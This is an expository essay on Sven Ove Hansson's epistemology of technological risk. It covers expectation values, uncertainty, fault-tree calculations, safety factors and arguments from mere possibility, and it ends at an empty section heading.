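# Sven Ove Hansson on the Epistemology of Technological Risk

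## What "risk" means, and why knowledge of it is a problem

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005) is a paper by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on how far people can know the risks of a technology. Hansson, born in 1951, came to philosophy from medicine and chemicals regulation. According to *CV for Sven Ove Hansson* (2016), he handled toxicology for the Swedish Factory Workers' Union in the 1970s and was secretary general of a government committee on hazardous chemicals in the 1980s. He then took two doctorates in philosophy and became a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2000.

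The paper is about risk analysis, a discipline that developed from the late 1960s, when public concern about new technologies brought engineers, natural scientists and social scientists together. Risk analysts try to make knowledge about risks as exact as possible, mainly for the managers and regulators who decide which technologies to use.

Hansson opens with the puzzle that knowledge about risk is "knowledge about the unknown". If a factory's managers knew for certain that it would explode, or that it would not, they would have no reason to speak of a risk of explosion. They speak of a risk because they do not know which will happen. In a companion paper, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he adds that people must also know something about a danger before it can count as a risk for them.

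This is not a contradiction, as a die shows. Nobody knows how the next throw will land, but anyone who knows that the die is fair knows that the probability of a six is one in six. The problem arises when the probability is unknown too. How much that matters depends on which of its several meanings "risk" has.

### Five senses of the word

All the uses share a negative colouring. A tourist who wants sun talks about the risk of rain, while a farmer whose crops are drying out talks about the chance of it. Beyond that they diverge. The 2005 paper distinguishes four senses. The 2004 paper adds a fifth, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry that Hansson wrote and revised in 2022. Smoking can illustrate them all:

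1. *An unwanted event that may or may not occur.* Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
2. *The cause of such an event.* Smoking itself is a health risk.
3. *The probability of such an event.* The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
4. *The expectation value of such events*, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes. If each of 1,000 smokers has a 10% probability of lung cancer, the risk to the group is 100 expected cases.
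5. *The fact that someone decides with known probabilities.* Researchers know the probabilities of smoking-related diseases so well that the choice whether to smoke can pass for a decision "under risk".

Doorn (2019), in *Sven Ove Hansson's contribution to Philosophy of Technology and Engineering*, recalls the 2004 paper as one of the first philosophy papers that addressed her as both an engineer and a philosopher. The distinctions matter to engineers, who mostly use "risk" for a probability, such as the probability that a bridge will collapse. But a probability belongs to a specified event. An electrical engineer who knows the probability of a power failure does not yet know the probability of a fire or an electric shock in the same system. Risk analysts wanted a figure for the total risk, and the expectation value provides one.

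### How expectation values work

Hansson explains the measure with an example of 200 deep-sea divers, each of whom has a 0.1% probability of dying in a certain operation. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Expectation values can also be added across different kinds of accident. If an operation has a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of another that kills one, the expected total is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths.

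An analyst can add up every type of possible accident in a nuclear power plant in the same way. Hansson quotes an example of the resulting jargon from a 1985 article by B. L. Cohen, about a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor-year. Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, so Cohen could write that such a meltdown contributes only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

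The sum leaves out how the deaths would come about. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 whether the 200 divers face separate dangers or all depend on one air supply that fails with a probability of 0.1%. With separate dangers, there is roughly an 18% probability that at least one diver dies, and hardly any that they all do. With the shared air supply, almost certainly nobody dies, but a failure kills all 200.

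The arithmetic is much older than this use of the word. Rechard, in *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types*, traces it to the pricing of annuities in about 1660. Insurers came to calculate the minimum price of a death benefit by multiplying the frequency of death at a given age by the sum they would have to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) introduced "risk" into risk analysis as a name for the expectation value. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years on the study. They wanted to compare the danger from nuclear plants with dangers that Americans already lived with, such as fires, dam failures and hurricanes, which required a common scale.

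The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study describes risk more loosely than the definition that later became standard, as a matter of both likelihood and consequences. Its graphs show how often accidents of each size would occur, so a reader can still tell a rare disaster from a common mishap. The team left it to a broader part of society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary after a review group reported in 1978. The expectation value remained in use and is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other.

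### What the measure leaves out

Hansson accepts the arithmetic, but he has two objections to treating its result as a full measure of what matters about a danger.

One problem is with weighting disasters by their probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people will die have the same expectation value, one death. Yet there are moral reasons to think one is worse than the other, and advocates of precaution in particular want to give large, improbable accidents more priority than their expectation value would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sharper case, in which someone might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so a rule to minimise expected deaths forbids this preference, even though the preference looks like ordinary caution about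 large disasters.

A defender of the method can reply that the case assumes fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one. An analyst could count a disaster that destroys a whole community as worse than the same number of scattered deaths, and then take the expectation value of the badness. This works, but the result is no longer a count that anybody could check against mortality figures, and the analyst has put a moral judgement into the scale. Another remedy is to report the entire distribution of possible consequences instead of reducing it to one number. Rechard notes that the 1985 US rules for radioactive waste disposal required this, while investors often measure risk by the variance of returns, that is, by how widely they scatter.

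Hansson's other objection is that the method is impersonal, because it adds up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them. Most people think it matters whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune, even when the probability of death is the same. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total risk to health. The neighbours bear all of that risk but receive a much smaller share of the benefits, and a standard comparison of risks with benefits leaves out this difference.

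Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in the machine-room of a chemical factory, which only one repairman is competent to stop. If he goes in, he has a 90% probability of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The alternative is to release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 people nearby to a 0.1% probability of death. Expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson holds that a rational decision-maker may still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to a single individual and infringe his rights.

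With these numbers, the refusal would spare one man, but about ten neighbours would die, and they have rights as well. The refusal is easier to accept in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's variant, where either one person faces a 0.9 probability of being killed or a hundred people face a probability of 0.01 each. The expected deaths are then 0.9 and 1, so the second option spreads the danger much more fairly with only a small increase in expected deaths. A rule that permits only the first option, however small the difference, seems to overlook fairness.

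The analyst might try to repair this too, by counting unfairness or the violation of rights as a further harm in the outcomes. The encyclopedia entry grants that outcomes can be defined that widely, but replies that the wrong may lie in taking the risk, which is not a property of any outcome. To adapt one of its examples, someone who throws a brick off a high building without looking has done something wrong even if the brick lands on empty ground.

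The measure still has its uses, and the best case for it is in Hansson's own 2004 paper. Suppose the expected number of traffic deaths in a region is 300 a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out. If the accidents are more or less independent, yearly totals will typically differ from those figures by only about twenty, so choosing the lower expectation value will almost surely save about a hundred lives that year. A single additive number also lets a regulator compare different kinds of danger and spend a limited budget where it saves the most lives. A regulator that refused to make such comparisons would save fewer people for the same money.

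However, the argument depends on large numbers. Hansson contrasts the seat belts with a single choice between a 0.001 probability of an event that kills 50 people and a 0.1 probability of one that kills one person. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know in advance that choosing the lower figure will lead to fewer deaths. If the case stands alone, he sees no compelling reason to choose it. Doing so may still be reasonable as part of a general policy covering many such decisions, such as all safety rules for cars, because random variations even out across them.

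Such groups have limits. No amount of grouping can even out a nuclear war. Decision-makers also cannot handle everything at once, and how they divide up the work affects the result. For example, protecting workers against radiation may get one priority when grouped with other radiation problems and another when grouped with other workplace problems.

So the reply works for frequent, moderate accidents whose frequencies are well known, but it is weaker for larger and rarer disasters. It does little to answer the complaint about fairness, since a policy can save the most lives overall and still put the same few people in danger every time. Hansson accepts that two dangers with the same expectation value may be equal in size, but denies that they must therefore be equally acceptable. Judging acceptability also requires knowing the social context, including who bears the risk and who benefits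 from it.

### Decisions under risk and under uncertainty

The objections so far assume that the probabilities are known. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, classifies decisions by how much is known about their outcomes. Hansson takes his terms from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). A decision is made under *certainty* if each action leads to one known outcome. It is made under *risk* if each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. For example, a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails is worth $2.50 on average, though the gambler cannot know how the coin will fall. A decision is made under *uncertainty* if the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful.

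Later usage of "uncertainty" is a little wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes cases where probabilities are only partly known, such as when a forecaster can say only that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Some writers reserve the term "decision under ignorance" for cases with no information about probabilities. Hansson uses "great uncertainty" for decisions in which information besides the probabilities is also missing.

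In decision theory, "risk" and "uncertainty" both describe what the decision-maker knows. In ordinary speech, risk is a feature of the world, while uncertainty is usually a state of mind. People readily call a danger a risk even when nobody can say how probable it is. The encyclopedia gives the example of the grass snake, which is not venomous. A walker who does not know this is uncertain whether the snake could poison her, but she runs no risk of being poisoned.

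Strictly speaking, decisions under risk hardly exist outside textbooks. Hansson finds clear cases only with dice, coins and similar devices that everyone supposes to be fair. Treating any other decision as one under risk is a simplification, though often a good one. An engineer can safely treat a machine component's failure frequency as known if it comes from long, well-documented experience. An expert's estimate for a new type of component is much less reliable, even if it is given to as many decimal places. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for making the simplification when nothing supports it.

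A Bayesian would object to this division, because in Bayesian decision theory a rational person gives every statement about the world a definite probability that expresses how strongly they believe it. Every decision is then a decision under risk. Hansson answers that human minds are too limited for this. People cope by provisionally treating most of their beliefs as certain, like a designer who questions a few parts of a product at a time and trusts the rest, and they reopen a question when the stakes change. For example, a man who has checked a revolver will say he knows it is unloaded, but he will start talking about probabilities if someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

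This shows that nobody could live entirely by Bayesian reasoning, but it may not stop an analyst from assigning a degree of belief to one particular accident. Risk analysts, however, promise something more objective than that. According to Hansson, all the main forms of technological risk analysis use probabilities to mean frequencies or tendencies in the world, and researchers who study how the public perceives risk treat the results as the "objective risk" against which to compare people's opinions. A degree of belief, however carefully formed, is itself an opinion, so analysts who want to measure risk as a probability or an expectation value need to base their probabilities on something else.

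## Why accident probabilities often cannot be known

Analysts who want more than an opinion about the probability of an accident can either count past accidents or calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. Hansson's central argument in the 2005 paper is that for many technologies neither method gives the probability of a serious accident.

### The roulette table and the jungle

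A gambler at a fair roulette wheel can work out the probability of every gain and loss. Hansson contrasts this gambler with an explorer who is about to enter a part of the jungle where no human has set foot. The explorer knows there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack. The jungle may also hold dangerous species that nobody has discovered.

Hansson thinks decisions about technology are more like the explorer's, yet risk analysts often proceed as if they were at the roulette table. He called this the tuxedo syndrome and renamed it the tuxedo fallacy in 2009. He warns that it creates an illusion of control, in which analysts and the people they advise may wrongly believe they know what the dangers are and how big they are.

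### Counting accidents

When a type of failure is common, counting past cases is a good way to estimate its probability. For example, an analyst can find out how often the airbags in a given car model fail in a crash by collecting statistics from collisions involving that model. A new model has no such statistics, and figures from earlier models can replace them only if the construction is essentially the same.

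Testing a technology before it is introduced can miss some of its risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, before airbags became common around 1990, safety engineers ran crash tests with dummies representing many body types, including infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured a considerable number of people, though most of the injuries were minor. Engineers greatly reduced these injuries by studying real accidents.

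Long use does not solve the problem if the accident is rare. Hansson gives the example of nuclear reactors, which have had too few severe accidents for anyone to estimate the probability of one from experience. When he wrote, most reactor types in use had never had a severe accident. The following illustration is not Hansson's. Suppose that reactors of one type have run for 500 reactor-years without a severe accident. There would be a 5% chance of such a record even if the true probability were as high as 1 in 170 per reactor-year. The record would also be no help in distinguishing a probability of 1 in 10,000 from Cohen's 1 in 100 million, because 500 reactor-years without a severe accident are very likely on either figure.

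### Calculating from components

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) makes use of the fact that even a new machine contains many familiar parts. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses a book on nuclear safety called *Safe Enough?*, describes how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a major reactor accident in the 1970s, when none had ever happened. The team calculated the probabilities of the chains of component failures and other events that would produce such an accident.

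Analysts draw such chains as a fault tree, a diagram with the serious accident at the top and the combinations of smaller failures that would lead to it below. They multiply the probabilities of two failures if both must happen together, and add them if either would be enough. Adding is nearly exact when both probabilities are small. Repeating this up the tree gives a probability for the accident.

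Hansson first objects that accidents can happen in more ways than anyone can think of beforehand, and that no method will find them all. Including a missing path could only raise the calculated probability of an accident, so even if every number in the tree is correct, the result is a minimum.

His second objection is that the multiplication may be wrong. Suppose an accident will happen if two safety valves both fail, and we know from experience that a valve of this type has a 1 in 500 probability of failing in a given year. Multiplying gives 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000. (The paper misprints this as 1/25000.) The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may not be. Poor maintenance may damage both valves, or another component may fail and expose both to extreme heat. Hansson holds that analysts cannot in practice identify all such connections and work out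 their effects.

An example, not from Hansson, shows how much shared causes of failure can matter. Suppose that 5% of each valve's failures come from causes that disable both valves at once. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.05 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000. The probability that both valves fail separately is (0.95 × 1/500)², or about 1 in 277,000. The total probability that both fail is therefore about 1 in 9,700, which is about 26 times the figure for independent valves.

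An analyst who knew the 5% could put it into the tree, but that percentage is hard to observe, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The result would be about 1 in 42,000 with 1%, and about 1 in 4,900 with 10%. Someone watching a hundred such pairs of valves would wait about a century, on average, to see one double failure. The calculation was meant to make up for missing accident statistics, but it requires statistics that are nearly as scarce.

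Adding more valves does not help much either. The encyclopedia entry describes three valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three failing would be one in a billion. But if 5% of failures disabled every valve in the hall, it would be about 1 in 20,000, nearly the same as with only two valves.

### Operators and estimators

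Accidents also depend on how people behave, including reactor staff in normal and extreme conditions and drivers on the road. Hansson points out that the same technology can be much more dangerous in one organisation than in another with a different attitude to safety. There may then be no single accident probability for the technology, because each plant has its own and a change of management can alter it. People also change their behaviour in response to safety measures. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) gives the example of drivers with better brakes, some of whom have driven faster or braked later.

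The people who estimate probabilities are another source of error. Psychologists call an estimator well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the statements she considers 90% probable turn out to be true. Hansson reviewed the evidence in his textbook *Decision Theory* (1994). Physicians were too confident in their own diagnoses, and geotechnical engineers were too confident in their estimates of the strength of a clay foundation. In a study of predictions about public events, as people's confidence rose from 50% to 100%, the share of correct predictions rose only from 50% to 75%.

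Weather forecasters and horse-race bookmakers are well calibrated in their own fields, but they soon find out whether they were right. An engineer who estimates the probability of a meltdown may never find out, so there is little reason to expect the same skill. Some of the overconfidence in quiz experiments may come from the way researchers chose the questions. In 2005 Hansson wrote only that overconfidence could create errors in risk analysis and that nobody knew how large its influence was. The textbook also quotes the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, who warned about the Reactor Safety Study that if experts state too narrow a range at each level of an analysis, the errors compound instead of cancelling out.

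Hansson still calls fault trees an efficient way to find weaknesses in a complex system. He objects only to treating their result as the total level of risk. In the valve example, the tree would show the designer that shared causes matter most, even if the 5% is a guess.

Hansson wrote in 2005 that scepticism about such calculations was growing, but nuclear regulators continued to use them. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Probabilistic safety goals for nuclear power plants* (2011) reports that many countries were developing safety goals as they moved to "risk-informed" regulation, in which the calculated risk is one consideration among several. This approach is closer to the use Hansson accepts than to the one he criticises.

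### Can a probability ever be missing?

So far "probability" has meant a frequency or tendency in the world. For a Bayesian it means a degree of belief, and none of these difficulties prevents a person from having one. Bayesians can cite a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising an expectation value with some set of probabilities. On this view, an engineer with consistent preferences who leaves out a second valve is acting on a probability of failure, whether or not she writes it down.

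Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem tests this view. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and one ball is drawn at random. People first choose between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black, and many choose red. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow, and many of the same people choose black or yellow.

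No set of probabilities fits both choices. The probability of red is one third, so preferring red in the first choice implies that the probability of black is less than one third. In the second choice yellow wins either way, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that the probability of black is more than one third. People seem to want to bet on known odds.

Savage thought that people who break his conditions in experiments need to improve their decision-making. The urn experiment doesn't settle whether he was right, but it does show that many people distinguish between a probability of one third that they know and one that they have guessed. A single number does not record that difference. Engineers have reason to make the same distinction between a failure rate based on thousands of valves and one based on an expert's judgement.

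Karl Popper raised a related problem, which he called the paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone has tossed a penny, a reasonable degree of belief that the next toss will be heads is one half. After a million tosses, half of them heads, it is still one half, so all that evidence seems to have made no difference.

A Bayesian has a good answer to this, which is that the evidence affects how easily the belief will change. Suppose the next ten tosses all come up heads. Someone who started with no information, and considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely, should now give heads a probability of 11/12. Someone who has seen the million tosses should stay very close to one half. But the answer also supports Charles Sanders Peirce, who discovered the paradox in 1878 and concluded that describing a state of belief takes two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of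 knowledge behind it. A risk analysis that reports only the probability leaves out how much knowledge supports it, which the decision-maker also needs.

Hansson's own reply is that human minds are too limited for Bayesianism, and he uses measurement as an example. Every instrument relies on theories about how it works, and a strict Bayesian could never fully believe those theories, so even a thermometer reading would involve many connected probabilities. People also live with some uncertainties without putting numbers on them, and a cruder attitude such as "It is possible that this may happen" may serve them better. He thinks the conduct of an ideal reasoner with unlimited powers has little relevance for them.

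Analysts can still assume that their thermometers work and assign degrees of belief to a few dozen events in a fault tree. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, defends this kind of work. He argues that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to rule out quantification, and then have trouble communicating uncertainty or carrying it through a chain of reasoning. He adds that Frank Knight, the economist to whom the idea is often traced, envisaged a scientific way to quantify subjective uncertainty.

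Cooke has a point, since words such as "possible" cannot be multiplied together in a fault tree. The Bayesian is also right that one can always assign a probability. But for severe accidents there are seldom enough results to check that probability against, and two careful teams may arrive at very different numbers, in which case neither could present its own as the "objective risk".

Hansson's "Can Uncertainty Be Quantified?" (2022) distinguishes eight major types of uncertainty, according to Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi's *Introduction* (2022) to the same journal issue. Many of these types can be expressed in numbers or in some other formal way, but no single model seems able to describe them all.

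This sounds milder than the phrase "nonquantifiable uncertainties" in the 2005 paper, but the later paper qualifies Hansson's wording more than his argument about accident probabilities. The 1994 textbook already described ways to express partial knowledge in numbers, such as saying that the probability of a major earthquake in an area within 20 years is between 5% and 20%. Such a range measures how much is unknown without supplying the missing probability. The encyclopedia entry, which Hansson revised in December 2022, still refers to dangers that "cannot be probabilized".

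### Designing for errors in the calculation

In the 2005 paper, Hansson concludes that engineers should protect people against dangers missing from the calculations. A factory may have reason to fit sprinklers even when the estimated probability of fire is too low to justify their cost, because a fire may start in a way that the estimate left out. Workers also need protection against a toxic gas leak, even if the gas is so well contained that a leak seems virtually impossible.

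Hansson presents this as a justification for what engineers already do. *Safe Design* and the encyclopedia entry describe three of their main principles:

- *Inherent safety* means removing a danger instead of controlling it. A factory that replaces a flammable material with a fireproof one no longer depends on having foreseen every spark.
- *Safety factors* are margins of strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the maximum load that its designers expect. The German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.
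- *Multiple barriers* are successive protections, each meant to work if the one before it fails. In Swedish plans for nuclear waste, a copper canister holds the waste, a layer of clay surrounds the canister, and both lie deep in rock.

Safety factors allow for heavier loads and weaker materials than designers expected, and statistics can partly describe both. They also allow for faulty theories, unknown types of failure and human error. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

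His best example begins with the *Titanic*, which had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Hansson says people therefore believed it was unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for only about half of those on board. He then imagines a new ship for which a PRA gives an extremely low probability of sinking. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved, and that money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong, in which case leaving them out would be disastrous.

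A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by giving the error a probability. Suppose lifeboats for 2,000 people cost $2 million and the calculated probability of sinking is one in a million. The cost per expected life saved is then $1,000 million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability of sinking rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the cost per expected life saved falls to about $10 million. So one can argue for the lifeboats and still weigh costs against lives. But the 1% is a guess about how reliable the analysts are, and it could not have come from a fault tree of the ship.

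### The case for probabilities in design

Margins and barriers cost money. Social Science Space's *We Need a New Science of Safety* (2016) treats risk management as a matter of engineering and economics, in which people should ask how much a safety measure costs and whether it is worth it. Hansson's argument does not show whether a measure is worth its cost. The possibility of an unforeseen fire is a reason to install sprinklers, but it is equally a reason to install a second set, and at some point the money would protect more people elsewhere.

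A safety factor also does not show how safe a design is. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that no single value of the factor has engineering significance, because both load and strength vary, and that the only rational measure of safety is the probability of failure or survival. For example, two beams with an average strength of 200 units and an average load of 100 both have a safety factor of 2. If load and strength follow bell curves, and each has a standard deviation of 10 for the first beam, the probability that its load exceeds its strength is less than one in a trillion. If the standard deviations for the second beam are 30 for the load and 40 for the strength, the probability is about 1 in 44.

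This is a serious objection to using a safety factor as a measure, because the second beam is clearly dangerous and the factor alone would not show it. But the "one in a trillion" figure for the first beam is much less trustworthy, because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where engineers have hardly any data. *Safe Design* notes that measurements of materials often cannot settle which of several standard curves is right. Replacing the first beam's bell curves with lognormal curves with the same averages and standard deviations but a longer upper tail raises the probability of failure more than 200 times, to about one in five billion.

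Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, offer a way to defend safety factors without treating them as measures of safety. They regard safety factor rules as methods for reaching a decision from incomplete data, not as criteria for what makes a decision right. A factor of 2 can then be a sensible rule for bridges even though it is a poor measure of how safe any particular bridge is.

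Hansson came to see the two approaches as complementary. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that PRA is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but that in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers without meaningful probabilities.

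A comparison can be sound even when the totals are wrong, as the two valves show. Suppose that giving each valve its own maintenance crew would cut the shared failures from 5% to 1%. The calculated probability of a double failure then falls to a little less than a quarter of its earlier value. If the valves fail twice as often as the analyst believed, both totals are badly wrong, but separate crews still reduce the probability about fourfold. A manager can therefore use the tree to choose between separate crews and another precaution against the same failures, but cannot rely on it to decide that the plant needs no sprinklers.

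Structural engineers who favour probabilities work in a similar way. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that a Bayesian reliability analysis should in principle account for all the uncertainties, but that in practice engineers still add other safeguards. These include quality assurance and "robustness design", which aims to keep local damage from collapsing the whole structure.

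## When unknown dangers should count

Like the explorer in Hansson's jungle, people who assess a new technology cannot list all its dangers. Hansson cites debates on biotechnology, in which specific risks have mattered less than vague fears, such as fears of new life-forms with unforeseeable properties.

Two of Hansson's examples support opposite conclusions. In one, somebody proposes to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better and will eventually replace the common earthworm. Biologists have answered every specific worry, for instance by showing that the new worm does not increase erosion or catch more diseases. Hansson thinks it would still not be irrational to refuse, because the worm may do harm in a way nobody has thought of.

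The other example is polywater, an alleged polymeric form of water. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater might "grow at the expense of normal water" until it replaced all the water on earth and ended life. Researchers soon showed that polywater does not exist. If they had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the original experiments, and people might still not know this.

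A general worry about a technology can remain after specific worries have been answered. Hansson's 1994 textbook lists fears about genetic engineering in order of increasing detail, from "unforeseen catastrophic consequences" to a modified AIDS virus that spreads like influenza. Virologists might rule out the modified AIDS virus, but some other catastrophe would remain possible. The builders of the first nuclear bomb calculated that it would not set off a reaction throughout the atmosphere, but no calculation could have ruled out a disaster they had not imagined. If the possibility of an unforeseen disaster were always reason enough to stop, however, nobody could do anything, since almost any decision could have disastrous consequences that nobody foresees.

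### Great uncertainty

Decision theorists usually assume that only the probabilities are missing. Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, distinguishes four other things that a decision-maker may lack:

- *Uncertainty of demarcation*: it is unclear what the options are. Someone may discover the safest way to dispose of nuclear waste a year after engineers have buried it.
- *Uncertainty of consequences*: the consequences of at least one option are unknown, as with the earthworm.
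- *Uncertainty of reliance*: it is unclear whether information from others, such as experts, is reliable.
- *Uncertainty of values*: the decision-maker's values are not precise enough, for example about how much the safety of people in the distant future should count.

The textbook describes three strategies for dealing with an unfinished list of options. Engineers can bury the waste permanently, store it temporarily while they look for a better method, or bury it so that later generations can retrieve it. Waiting is a poor choice if the problem gets worse with time, and retrievable burial is a poor choice if the best permanent method is much safer. Unknown consequences are harder to deal with because nobody knows what to look for.

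### Four criteria

Hansson proposes four criteria for deciding when unknown dangers deserve attention.

The first is *asymmetry of uncertainty*. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and nobody has a reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other. Introducing the earthworm, by contrast, involves much more uncertainty than not introducing it. Hansson considers this asymmetry necessary but not sufficient for taking unknown dangers seriously.

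*Novelty* matters because unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested things. Releasing a new substance into the stratosphere is more novel than building another bridge. Sometimes evidence shows that a thing is less new than it looks. Before more powerful particle accelerators opened, physicists sometimes feared that the higher energies would create a new phase of matter that would absorb every atom on earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space with the same or higher energies hit the earth all the time.

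*Limits in space and time* make unknown effects less urgent. Global emissions and chemically stable pesticides lack such limits, which is partly why they are serious problems.

The last criterion is *interference with complex systems in balance*, such as ecosystems and the atmosphere. Their balance may be impossible to restore after a major disturbance. Hansson adds that the same is arguably true of economies, which would be a reason for piecemeal reform.

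A sceptic might reply that nobody knows how much disturbance such systems can take. If causes are chaotic, a small change in the liturgy of the Church of England might set off an ecological disaster in Africa. Hansson answers that planning would then be pointless even where people think they are well informed, and that experience does not support this bleak view. Ecosystems can withstand some influences and not others. He admits that people have less systematic knowledge of what technological, economic and social systems can withstand.

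Hansson offers the criteria only as informal aids to judgement and does not expect probability theory or any other exact method to replace them. To give novelty a numerical weight, for example, an analyst would need to know how often new things lead to disaster and how severe the disasters are, which is the kind of information that is missing.

Polywater reveals a gap in the list, because it seems to meet all four criteria. Making it looked more dangerous than not making it, the substance was new, and it would have spread without limit and destroyed every ecosystem. Someone who relied on the list alone in 1969 could well have stopped the research. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson also dismisses the warning because polywater's alleged properties were highly implausible chemically. People can make up any number of chemical doomsday stories, and he sees no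 reason to single out this one.

### Arguments from mere possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) looks at how people argue from such possibilities in debates about nanotechnology, which works with structures on the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared that it would lead to mind control or to self-replicating machines that replace the human race. Enthusiasts hoped for cheap solar energy and even the revival of frozen bodies. Each side saw how uncertain the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own.

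Hansson calls their reasoning a *mere possibility argument*. It has a negative and a positive form:

- *Negative*: A can lead to B. B should not be realised. Therefore A should not be realised.
- *Positive*: A can lead to B. B should be realised. Therefore A should be realised.

Such an argument can be good enough to act on. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to stop him because the pistol may be loaded, even without any sign that it is. It is much less reasonable to stop research on devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ because the devices may prove toxic after years of use. The devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

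These arguments are difficult to use because there is no limit to how many can be made. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, or only those that support one's existing opinion. In 2020 he added that the selection is especially likely to be biased when wealthy or passionate groups campaign on one side only. He proposes two tests that make people look for opposing possibilities.

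#### The test of alternative effects

To apply this test, one looks for an opposite effect of the same action. Suppose a critic argues against nanotechnology (A) because it may lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour (B). One might reply that A may also lead to implants that help disabled people move and feel their bodies again (B′). The reply defeats the critic's argument if, given A, B′ is at least as plausible as B, and if realising B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.

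Hansson writes the conclusion as "A should be realized", but he weakens this in a footnote. If realising B′ is only *equally* urgent, the reply cancels the argument against nanotechnology without giving a reason in its favour. One could add that even if restoring movement is more urgent, B and B′ are only two of countless possible effects, and a third could change the balance again.

In another of Hansson's examples, armies might use flying robots the size of insects for attacks, but might also use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. The critic can answer that terrorists might use them too, and a defender can reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson does not settle the dispute, but he values the test because it makes people examine the assumptions behind such arguments.

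#### The test of alternative causes

The other test is whether B might happen just as well without A. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Here A is the development of nanotechnology and B is growing inequality. Hansson points out that the world already has large divides in sanitation, food technology and medicine, and that any useful new technology is likely to create another, including those that would receive the money if nanotechnology did not. Since growing inequality is no less plausible without nanotechnology, it is not a reason to single out nanotechnology.

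The footnote's caveat also applies here. If inequality will grow equally with or without nanotechnology, that is no argument for developing it. The test also doesn't show that the inequality is harmless. If ten technologies each widen the gap between rich and poor, the defenders of each can point to the other nine, and nobody has to take responsibility for the combined effect. The worry then concerns technology policy in general. Hansson applies the same reasoning to the hope that nanotechnology may provide cheap desalination. Biotechnology may provide it too, so without a credible outline of a solution, this hope is at most an argument for funding research in general.

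In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary", because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. He suggests treating them as steps towards stronger ones. Hansson would probably not object, since he calls the two tests only "a first beginning".

### When inaction is dangerous too

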